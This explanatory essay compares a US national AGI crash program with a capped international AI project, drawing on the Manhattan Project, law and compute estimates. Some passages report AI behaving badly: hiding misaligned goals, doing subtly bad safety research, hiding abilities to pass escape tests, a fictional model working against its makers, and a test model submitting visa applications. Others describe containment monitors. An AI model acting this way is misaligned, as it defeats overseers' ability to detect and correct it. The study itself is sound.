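# A national AGI Manhattan Project or an international project with a capability ceiling

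## What separates the two kinds of project?

In a national AGI crash program, one government leads and funds an urgent effort to build artificial general intelligence before other countries do. In a capped international project, several states develop advanced AI together, or under shared rules, and keep it below an agreed level of capability until they have met conditions for going further.

The best-known official proposal for a national project dates from November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of trade with China, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*. Proposals for an international project go back at least a year further. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single multinational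 lab with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. In Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China slow down together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as people can. An AGI could do both an accountant's job and a chip designer's, whereas AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, can do neither. Definitions differ on how capable such an AI must be. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, reserves the term for AI that does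 essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human experts. The Commission's definition is more demanding, requiring systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These differences matter when someone proposes to stop at "human level".

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter test. Under their test, a superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole research field, who spend ten years on a single problem. It would also finish perhaps ten times sooner.

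Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI. They measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Hausenloy and colleagues, for example, suggested that states forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP outside their shared lab.

Training produces a model's weights, which *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes as billions or trillions of numbers that developers adjust repeatedly until the system does its task well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having to repeat the training. MacAskill's plan therefore gives each founding state only an encrypted part of the weights, so that no single member could take the model and leave.

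In an intelligence explosion, AI progress becomes very fast because a model that can do a research team's work helps build a better model, which does the work faster, and so on. MacAskill's example is a 100,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency within a year. Genewein and colleagues put the recent pace at about threefold a year, and they consider an explosion possible but far from certain. Growth of this kind normally runs into frictions and flattens out, but nobody knows at what point that would happen in AI research.

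A capability ceiling is a limit on how capable AI systems may become, which the parties agree to keep until stated conditions are met. In Plan A, the United States and China raise the limit together during the early 2030s, then stop at about the level of top human experts while safety research catches up. States can define the ceiling as a cap on training compute, which inspectors can measure, or as a limit on what a system can do in tests, which is closer to the underlying concern but harder to measure.

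### The project of 1942 to 1946

The Manhattan Project was the American program, with British and Canadian help, that built the first atomic bombs. The U.S. government committed to a full-scale effort in 1942, after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and gave the job to the Army Corps of Engineers under Brigadier General Leslie Groves. *The Manhattan Project* (Fehner and Gosling, 2012), a U.S. Department of Energy history, gives a peak workforce of 130,000 and a cost of $2.2 billion by the end of the war. (The date for that cost seems slightly early. A monthly ledger that a reader posted under an article by the historian Alex Wellerstein reaches $2.19 billion only in December 1946, and totals about $1.75 billion through August 1945.) Turnover was high, so far more people worked on the project than were employed at its peak. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) estimates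 that about half a million people did so during the war, or one American in 250. Because of secrecy and the fear of a major accident, Groves put the plants at remote sites in Tennessee and Washington State. The bomb laboratory was on a mesa in New Mexico. The project had a single military aim, to build a working atomic bomb in time to affect the war. In 1946 Congress transferred the project from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

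*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) treats massive funding and strategic urgency as the two features that would make an AGI project a Manhattan Project. The original Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program each took about 0.4% of U.S. GDP at their peak, which Levin and Maas converted to about $80 billion a year in 2020. They saw no need to gather scientists at a secluded site, since a government could quietly support companies and spread the work over many sites. They also assumed that private firms could not spend on this scale, which is no longer true. By March 2025, Aguirre wrote that the people and money going into AI equalled a dozen Manhattan Projects. Since size alone no longer distinguishes a crash program, the distinguishing feature would be a government that directs the work toward beating a rival.

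The analogy also fails when it comes to theft. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own industry, which took some 600,000 people according to estimates Wellerstein mentions. A thief who copies model weights needs only enough chips to run them.

### Who takes part, and what for

The two proposals differ in who takes part, a single state or several, and in whether the project aims to get ahead of rivals or to hold a limit. These differences are independent, so an international project can still aim to get ahead, as the one in MacAskill's essay does. He models it on Intelsat, the international consortium that built up satellite communications. Several governments would own and oversee the work, with the United States holding 52% of the votes. But the project "eventually builds superintelligence", and its members would pool their resources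 partly to stay well ahead of everyone else. MacAskill does want room to slow down along the way, and thinks that even pauses of a few months could be very valuable. However, he would leave slowing down to the discretion of the project's managers rather than commit the project to a ceiling.

| | To get ahead (no ceiling) | To hold a limit (ceiling) |
|---|---|---|
| **One state** | A U.S. program to race to AGI (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission) | A state that stops its own project at human level (hypothetical) |
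| **Several states** | "Intelsat for AGI" (Forethought) | MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues); Plan A (AI Futures Project) |

The top right cell, where a government would build up to human level and then stop whatever its rivals did, has no fully worked-out example. One partial case is fictional. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts an ending of AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, in which decision-makers halt development after signs that their AI has turned against its intended goals, despite heavy pressure from Chinese competitors. This is an emergency pause, and it leads to cooperation between the two powers. The other case is a recommendation from Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote both scenarios. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in their write-up of an interview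 for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. He argues that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing American progress would slow both. A state that adopted a ceiling alone would then lose less ground than it seems to, but if he is wrong it would fall behind, which is probably why the cell has so few examples.

The two kinds of project may differ more in what happens after the first systems are built than in what those systems can do. The Commission wants an AI that outperforms the sharpest human minds at every task. Plan A pauses at what Kokotajlo calls "top-expert-dominating AI", which is roughly the same capability. The Commission's recommendation names no level at which work would stop, whereas under Plan A everyone stays at that level for years. MAGIC's limit starts much lower. Its researchers would first build provably safe models that match existing ones, and would move on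 to more capable models only after succeeding.

### Why stop near human level?

Supporters of a ceiling mostly want to delay superintelligence, but some would still let AI reach human level, partly so that it can work on the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI much smarter than people reliably do what people intend. Nobody yet knows how to do this, and human researchers may be too slow to find out. Kokotajlo said in the interview that a decade of purely human research probably would not be enough. He finds it plausible that the work would take a few years with a billion trustworthy human-level AIs that think a hundred times faster than people. The idea is older than Plan A. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes OpenAI's plan, possibly since abandoned, to build an automated alignment researcher of about human ability and have it align the stronger systems that come next.

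A ceiling at the top human level may also leave people able to correct their mistakes. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for Plan A, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that systems at this level would resemble today's closely enough that today's alignment techniques might more or less work on them. If the techniques fail, other safeguards would remain. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that smuggling the weights out over the network would take decades. Staff would search everyone who enters or leaves, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch the systems and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Alexander says none of this would contain a superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that much harder alignment problems are likely to appear only above the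 ceiling, at levels where humanity could not recover from a failure.

The weak point in the argument is that people can only correct mistakes they notice. Kokotajlo himself worries that a capable AI that ends up with the wrong goals, and understands its situation, may behave well until it no longer has to. The human-level systems would therefore first need to help make themselves trustworthy, since until then they might deliberately do subtly bad safety research. Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% in a world that carries out Plan A, but he prefers the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

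People who favour a ceiling also disagree about where it should go. An AI that can do alignment research can very likely do ordinary AI research too, and so could set off the intelligence explosion the ceiling is meant to prevent. *An International Agreement* would therefore stop development before AI reaches that point. Aguirre would also stay below AGI, and would build "Tool AI" that never combines high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. Plan A accepts the risk so that AIs can do alignment research. Whether that is sensible depends on whether overseers can see what the AIs are working on and how much compute each line of work gets. Inspectors inside a shared, monitored data centre might be able to do this, but a government running a secret project would have to be trusted to oversee itself.

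### Recognising the level and holding it

The main objection to all this is that it may not be possible to stop at "human level". Aguirre, who supports strict limits, asks which humans and which capabilities the phrase refers to. Levin and Maas noted in 2020 that an AI able to understand even high-school English could also memorise all of Wikipedia. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. They mention AI that found, checked and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. By the time a system's weakest skills reach human level, its strongest will be far past it, and those may well include the dangerous ones. MacAskill's draft treaty would, if necessary, have an expert committee decide when AGI has arrived, but it doesn't specify what the committee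 should measure.

Enforcing a capability ceiling could be harder than deciding where to set it. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence on its own, so the ceiling would depend entirely on people's willingness to enforce it. A fixed compute cap also weakens with time. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, after five years the cap would allow a model that would have needed about 240 times as much compute at the outset. Drafters can respond by lowering the cap or by also slowing algorithmic research, which Plan A tries to do. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that this would be enough, because researchers might still discover and publish a method so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Another reader replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute.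 If that estimate is roughly right, controls on big data centres also slow the discovery of better algorithms, and the ceiling would last longer than the first commenter feared.

The most promising reply to the problem of recognition is to test whether a system could hack or talk its way out of its data centre, rather than how closely it resembles humans. In Alexander's account of Plan A, which uses this test, researchers would deliberately create misaligned models under very tight controls, measure how well they hack and persuade, and make sure that these abilities fall short of what an escape would take. Overseers can at least run such a test, though a model that hides its abilities could pass it. They would also need a wide margin below the danger point, because AIs that do research at human level could make large advances between tests.

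## What would a national AGI crash program involve?

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of its 2024 report, describes the proposed program in fewer than 150 words. It recommends that Congress fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, with funding to match. It would also have the secretary of defense give a "DX" rating to items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem". Despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the proposal would mostly make the government a very large customer of existing companies, and it does not call for a government laboratory.

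The program's goal is not entirely clear, because the Commission's definition of AGI contains two different tests. The easier one is to be at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, and the harder one is to surpass the sharpest human minds. An AI that only equalled people would pass only the easier test. A program that took the harder test literally would be aiming at something close to superintelligence.

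A DX rating moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. Under *Subpart 11.6* of the federal purchasing rules, rated orders are either DO or DX. DO orders take preference over unrated orders, and DX orders over both. NDIA, a defence industry association, says the vast majority of Pentagon contracts carry a DO rating and very few programs get DX. Suppliers have ten working days to accept or reject a DX order in writing, and fifteen for a DO order, according to *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024), a guide from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the system. Companies pass the rating on to their own American suppliers, so the rating on a data centre order would also apply to orders for transformers from American manufacturers.

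For an AGI project, a DX rating would help most with equipment that American factories make. It has no legal force abroad, so it could not oblige TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of America's AI chips, to do anything at its plants in Taiwan. It also would not decide which of two AI companies with DX orders is supplied first, since all DX orders rank equally. The rating doesn't increase total supply, so some other buyer has to wait longer.

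The recommendation sets no budget or deadline, names no agency to run the program, and doesn't address safety or who would own and direct the finished system. Congress could set the budget and choose the agency when it wrote a bill. The missing safety rules are more serious, because they would have to restrain the same officials whose job is to win the race. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes what such rules might be. Under this plan, Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block a new training run, and both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Teams would report on their models at fixed intervals, and also whenever training compute (adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor or a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Leaders could also abandon the race if they found that nobody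 could run it safely. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, responded to the Commission by calling an AGI race "a suicide race", because it expects AGI to set off an intelligence explosion.

### The project that Aschenbrenner forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a hedge fund, published a much fuller picture in June 2024, five months before the Commission reported. His *Situational Awareness* is a 165-page online monograph (Fortune, 2025). In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the U.S. government will take charge of AGI development whether or not anyone thinks it should. He considers this the least bad option, mainly because he doubts that a start-up can keep out Chinese spies or should command what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world.

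He expected the mood in Washington to change around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI helped novices make a bioweapon or hacked a critical system on its own, or after officials discovered Chinese spies in the leading labs. He expected the project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. He modeled the timing on the Covid pandemic, when officials dismissed the threat for weeks and then Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. After Einstein's letter to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money.

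Aschenbrenner thinks the government would more likely work with the labs as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with them and the big cloud companies, than employ AI researchers through the army, though he allows that it might. In his scenario, the leading labs would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his). A few hundred researchers would move to a SCIF, a secure facility for handling classified information, and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. The state would guard the data centres, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

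The AGI project would have public funding and perhaps Senate-confirmed leaders, unlike the wartime project, which officials hid from Congress and even from the vice president. Aschenbrenner otherwise says little about who would command it. He calls the project's competence perhaps the most important open variable and complains that hardly anyone has worked on it. His chapter is more a forecast with a list of requirements than a design.

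The political half of the forecast has done badly so far. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked it in May 2026 and found no lab merger and no trillions from Congress, although most of the technical and infrastructure predictions he examined were holding up. The result is provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later, but it suggests that fast technical progress alone won't lead to a government takeover as automatically as Aschenbrenner supposed.

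Merging the labs might not solve the security problem either. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for more government involvement, says that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. If so, a merged project would inherit some of the spies and have to find them through vetting while racing to build AGI.

### A takeover in stages

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, the government's involvement grows in steps. The leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, starts with ordinary Defense Department contracts in late 2026. In February 2027 it shows officials an AI that is nearly as good as the best human hackers. The president receives a memo with options up to full nationalisation, but advisers warn that a takeover could stall the company's progress, and the government settles for stricter security terms in its contract.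 China steals the model's weights anyway. The White House then puts military and intelligence personnel on the company's security team.

By May, everyone who works on the models has two months to get a security clearance. Some foreigners and people with suspect politics lose their roles, and so do staff who sympathise with AI safety, because the company fears they will talk to outsiders. In August, officials draw up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. In October, a whistleblower reveals that the newest model may be working against its makers. The government responds by joining company leaders on an Oversight Committee. It considers replacing the chief executive but gives up after employees protest.

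This scenario is fiction, but its individual steps are hard to call far-fetched, since each is a modest response to the latest alarm. It also differs from Aschenbrenner's version in important ways. The American labs never merge. The state backs the leader and threatens to take away the others' computers, while China pools its researchers and chips much earlier. The security measures also make the project less safe in one respect, since they remove some of the people most likely to report that something is wrong. In the more hopeful ending of AI 2027, the superintelligence serves the committee of company leaders and officials and helps them further their own goals.

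### How much control the law allows

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence and provides most of the powers short of ownership. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates these powers by how much they can force a company to do. As of February 2026, the act was due to run through September 2026, so any program built on it depends on Congress continuing to renew it.

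| Degree of control | Legal basis | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Companies report on training runs and safety tests | Defense Production Act, Title VII | President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since rescinded |
| The state buys AI services and attaches security terms | Ordinary contracts | Routine |
| Government orders go first | Defense Production Act, Title I (priorities) | Routine, though DX ratings are rare |
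| The state compels contracts, or decides who gets chips and data centres | Title I (compelled contracts and allocation) | Metals in the Korean War, medical supplies in the pandemic |
| The state owns the labs | Probably a new act of Congress | No American AI lab |

A real crash program would probably need to operate in the fourth row, where the law is least settled. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that if the government allocated enough of the country's AI chips to its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would keep their names and shareholders, but the effect would be close to nationalisation. A literal reading of the act seems to permit this. Whether it would work without approval from Congress or the courts is disputed, and Rozenshtein notes that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Outright seizure would be harder still,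 because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not take over the steel mills without authority from Congress.

In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the act against Anthropic, an AI company that would not let the Pentagon use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought the case would depend on whether the government wanted an existing product on new terms or a new product. The act's language on allocation might cover an existing product. An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend, partly because, by default, the regulations let companies refuse orders for things they don't supply. By the same reasoning, an order to build AGI would also be hard to defend, since no company has AGI to sell. The government could reply that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology,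 but no court has tested that argument.

The government was able to put pressure on Anthropic without a court ruling. Duffy writes in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the dispute ended when the government designated Anthropic a national security supply chain risk, a step she calls legally dubious. Rozenshtein had already observed that a credible threat can be enough, and that other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. The labs could agree to a "voluntary" merger for the same reason, because they could not be sure of winning if they refused.

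### How large a training run could it fund?

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, made an estimate for the research group Epoch AI. They assumed that the government would pool private computing resources and spend the same share of GDP as the great projects of the past. The Manhattan Project's peak of 0.4% would come to about $122 billion a year in 2025. For Apollo they used 0.8%, twice the figure that Levin and Maas gave, which makes $244 billion. Their calculation spends the larger sum every year for three years:

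0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2×10^10 FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2×10^29 FLOP

The 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, assuming a dollar buys 30% more computing speed each year. The run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and achieves 40% of the chips' theoretical speed. The final 2 reflects that the chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers used for the price.

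Their second estimate is based on projected Nvidia sales. By 2027 American companies would hold the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a standard AI chip of the time, which Berg and Ho say could do about 3×10^29 FLOP in 100 days. An H100 does roughly 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so on the assumptions of the first estimate the total is nearer 2×10^29. They settle on 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of schedule. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest run known in mid-2025. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could supply this power, for example by giving the project priority access to gas plants already planned for 2027.

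The Apollo-sized program would spend about $195 billion a year on hardware, which is no more than American companies were already expected to spend. On the trend that Berg and Ho projected, those companies would spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware over the same period. Much of the speed-up would come from pooling the chips under one organisation, which would multiply the compute of the largest project by four or five and would by itself bring progress in scale forward by about a year.

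But those chips are already in use. If a national project took most of them for 100 days, their owners could not use them to serve customers or run experiments. The budget also doesn't cover buying the companies. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion, so buying that one lab at that price would take more than a year and a half of the larger budget. Berg and Ho add that developers normally work up to a giant run through smaller ones, which takes time that extra money can only partly reduce, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips when the government most wanted them. The 2027 date therefore looks optimistic, even if the government started at once.

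### Is AGI like the bomb in 1942?

A crash program only makes sense if more money can speed up the work. Levin and Maas use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a weapon by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend it on. By 1942 physicists had broken the problem into parts, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, that separate teams could work on at the same time. Levin and Maas call this stage a "runway". As an example of a government that misjudged it, they cite the Pentagon's research agency, which spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 pursuing what would now count as AGI, with only a primitive idea of what it would take.

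In 2020 they thought AI had probably not reached the runway, partly because no AI lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although several technology companies could have afforded it. Labs have since secured that much funding. Investors may be paying for products that will sell even if they fall short of AGI, and progress may still depend more on a missing idea than on another data centre. But developers have spent years turning more compute into more capable models, and for capabilities at least, the comparison with 1942 now seems better than the comparison with 1932.

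It is less clear that a government could still speed up AGI development by much. Levin and Maas described a sprint, very roughly, as 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects. Pooling the industry's chips would give four or five times. Reaching even ten times would also require the government to at least double the industry's spending, at a cost of about $500 billion a year, or about twice Apollo's share of GDP. A crash program now would join a sprint that private companies have already begun, whereas in 1942 the government had the field almost to itself.

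Alignment may also be at an earlier stage than capabilities, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that researchers may not solve it within the next few years. If alignment is where nuclear physics was in 1932 and capabilities are where it was in 1942, extra money would speed up the development of dangerous systems more than the means of controlling them. A program could fund safety research instead, but the same money might produce less progress there.

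Other critics object to the analogy on economic rather than scientific grounds. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, argues that it is too late for governments to monopolise the technology because the main actors, the intellectual property and the investment are all private. The historian Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, points out that companies fund AI with junk bonds and elaborate financial engineering, and repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. A state that took over the AI industry would take on its debts and shareholders, and would find it expensive to divert chips from paying customers or to halt the work.

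Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, contrasts how nuclear weapons and AI do harm. A nuclear weapon does damage when a leader decides to use it, whereas a released AI model can do harm much later, through any of the millions of people with access to it. Two experts she quotes see no nuclear equivalent. A secret national project would not recall the models already in use. Gibbons shares Aschenbrenner's worry about chief executives making such decisions alone, but her account also weakens the case for his remedy. The American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with that. Moving control of a superintelligence from a company to the White House could likewise leave it with one person, unless the law required others to agree.

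Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, go further and compare AI with electricity and the internet. If they are right, there may be no single finished device for a crash program to deliver, and a country would gain more from using AI widely than from being first to a particular model. Aschenbrenner notes that nuclear technology also had civilian uses, and that Boeing went from building bombers to building airliners. That is a fair reply to the claim that a general-purpose technology can't have a military project, but it also suggests that Boeing's B-29 bomber is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project. The B-29 cost more than the atomic bomb, and the government got it by contract from a private company, which is much closer to what the Commission proposed.

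## Does the United States or China already have such a program?

As of early December 2026, neither government appears to be running a crash program for AGI. American officials often talk as if they were in a race, but private companies still build the frontier models and mostly decide what to build next. Public evidence suggests that China's government cares more about using AI in its factories and selling it abroad than about being first to superintelligence. The conclusion about China is less certain because outsiders would have trouble detecting a secret program there.

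### The Genesis Mission

The closest American candidate is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. In the order, Trump compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has also called the American AI effort "Manhattan Project 2." His department leads the mission and inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories.

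The Genesis Mission's work is quite different from that of an AGI Manhattan Project. The mission is a national effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI and strengthen American leadership in the field, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use*. Fifteen federal agencies take part, along with companies, universities and the national laboratories. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced that agencies had committed more than $5 billion and chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications (Stan 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*).

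If agencies divided the money evenly, each project would get about $18 million, which is a generous research grant but won't pay for a frontier model. Even if agencies spent the whole sum in one year, it would be about 2% of the Apollo-sized annual budget that Berg and Ho considered. By their projections, American companies spend the same sum on AI hardware in roughly eight days.

The purpose of the money matters more than the amount. In an AI-for-science project, researchers might train a model to predict how a new alloy behaves under heat, and they would judge it by whether the alloy works. Engineers in an AGI project would use most of their chips to train ever more general models, and would judge each model by how many kinds of work it could do. An AGI project also has to concentrate its resources, since a single training run may need most of the available chips, whereas the Genesis Mission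 spreads its money over hundreds of teams.

None of the mission's announced goals commits it to building AGI. It is a program that uses AI for research, so calling it a Manhattan Project for AGI is a mistake. But the computers, data and staff it assembles could later serve an AGI project, and methods for automating chemistry or physics research might also help automate AI research. If Congress ever wanted a civilian agency to run a crash AGI program, the Energy Department would be an obvious choice.

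### The "Super Intelligence Force"

In the autumn of 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. In federal documents, the phrase can now refer to ordinary AI, such as a chatbot that helps schoolchildren with homework, so its use alone is not evidence of a plan to build superintelligence.

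On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with four leaders. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The others are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and to the White House chief of staff. Their job is to coordinate federal efforts so that America keeps its lead, and to consult groups that range from AI companies to religious organisations, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The story mentions no budget. Trump had not said what powers the group would have when The News International published *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

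The White House's AI task force held its first official meeting on October 15. Members adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. They also asked the president's outside science advisers to assess the risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). According to the White House, the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

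Much of the group's other work concerns incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon member, will build a system for labs to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The group's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Clayton will also help run a working group on a voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September, which Trump calls "morally binding". The leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. Without new rules, it isn't obvious what they could do to a company that ignored this warning, but the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic suggests that officials can find ways to apply pressure.

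All this looks more like the start of a safety inspectorate than the headquarters of a crash program. The group could still become something else, because it already brings together intelligence and defence officials, and they would learn a good deal about what the labs have built from a working reporting system. In the fictional scenario AI 2027, the government's takeover also starts with modest arrangements like these. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the goal was to "stay the leaders in superintelligence" and to put the interests of Americans first, as quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). A president could use those words to justify either tighter supervision of the labs or a race.

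### A race that companies are supposed to win

Official US rhetoric presents AI as a race. The administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and in September 2026 Trump declared that whoever wins AI wins. The headline on the government's AI policy site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, reads "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it."

The less dramatic explanation below that headline is that the country with the largest "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. The listed measures include faster permits for data centres, exports of American chips and models to allies, and a competition for schools. These make sense in a contest for market share but, apart from the data centre permits, would contribute much less to a secret effort to gain a decisive military advantage before China does.

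Trump has also been fairly clear that he expects private companies to win the race. In a June 2026 order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he credited the American lead to private industry's talent and the government's refusal to burden it with regulation. The order's policy statement, in the Federal Register (2026), commits the government to working with companies to harden computer systems and protect American intellectual property from theft. The government therefore accepts part of Aschenbrenner's worry about spies but not his remedy.

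American policy toward China has not been consistent with an all-out race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on powerful chips, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 to China under certain conditions. A government that believed the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world would probably not let its main rival buy the hardware. Officials may believe this and still give in to commercial pressure, though, so the chip sales are better evidence of what the government does than of what anyone in it thinks.

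### What became of the Commission's recommendation?

Congress does not appear to have created the program that the Commission asked for in 2024. Two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, were still arguing for it in a February 2025 interview with Axios (2025). Dubach found that the program still had no funding as of May 2026.

Members of Congress have been considering AI and China in other ways. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models. Its first recommendation is to build a cheap American open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, because American businesses are adopting Chinese ones. Public ownership has come up mainly as a question about money. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) treats government stakes as a possible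 way to share the wealth that AI creates, which is separate from controlling what the companies build.

The Commission has moved on to other priorities. Its top recommendation in 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft, which would combine scattered tools of economic pressure, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. In August 2026 Kuiken, by then vice chair, called a national data strategy "our most important recommendation" in an interview that the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). The Commission argued that American companies have nearly used up the open internet as training material, while China is collecting factory and business data that nobody can scrape from the web.

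The Commission's next annual report came out on November 18, 2026, with 30 recommendations, ten of them marked as key. AI, chips and data security were prominent, as Radio Free Asia reported in *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The topics listed for the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) include "the AI tech stack" and the conversion of data into "assets and ammunition", but not AGI. The Commission has not disowned the 2024 proposal, and its researchers still use the same definition of AGI. But it has given priority to other topics, perhaps because private investors had already provided the money it wanted from Congress.

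### Is China racing to superintelligence?

When the Commission published its 2024 proposal, one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The Commission's report offered little evidence for this. AGI came up only a handful of times in its 793 pages, always in passages that recommended an American program. Critics also found basic mistakes, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and a description of the company OpenAI as a model. They compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles, but the Soviet Union turned out to have four while the United States had dozens.

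These criticisms show that the Commission didn't prove its claim, but the claim could still be true. Better evidence comes from what the Chinese state says it wants and what it supports.

China's best-known AI strategy, from 2017, aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan reads like industrial policy, though people often quote it as a plan for dominance. Its target was a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion at the time, which is less than American companies were later projected to spend on AI hardware in a single year. It also called for AI laws and ethical norms. But the strategy predates modern chatbots, and the government's aims may have changed a great deal in the nine years since.

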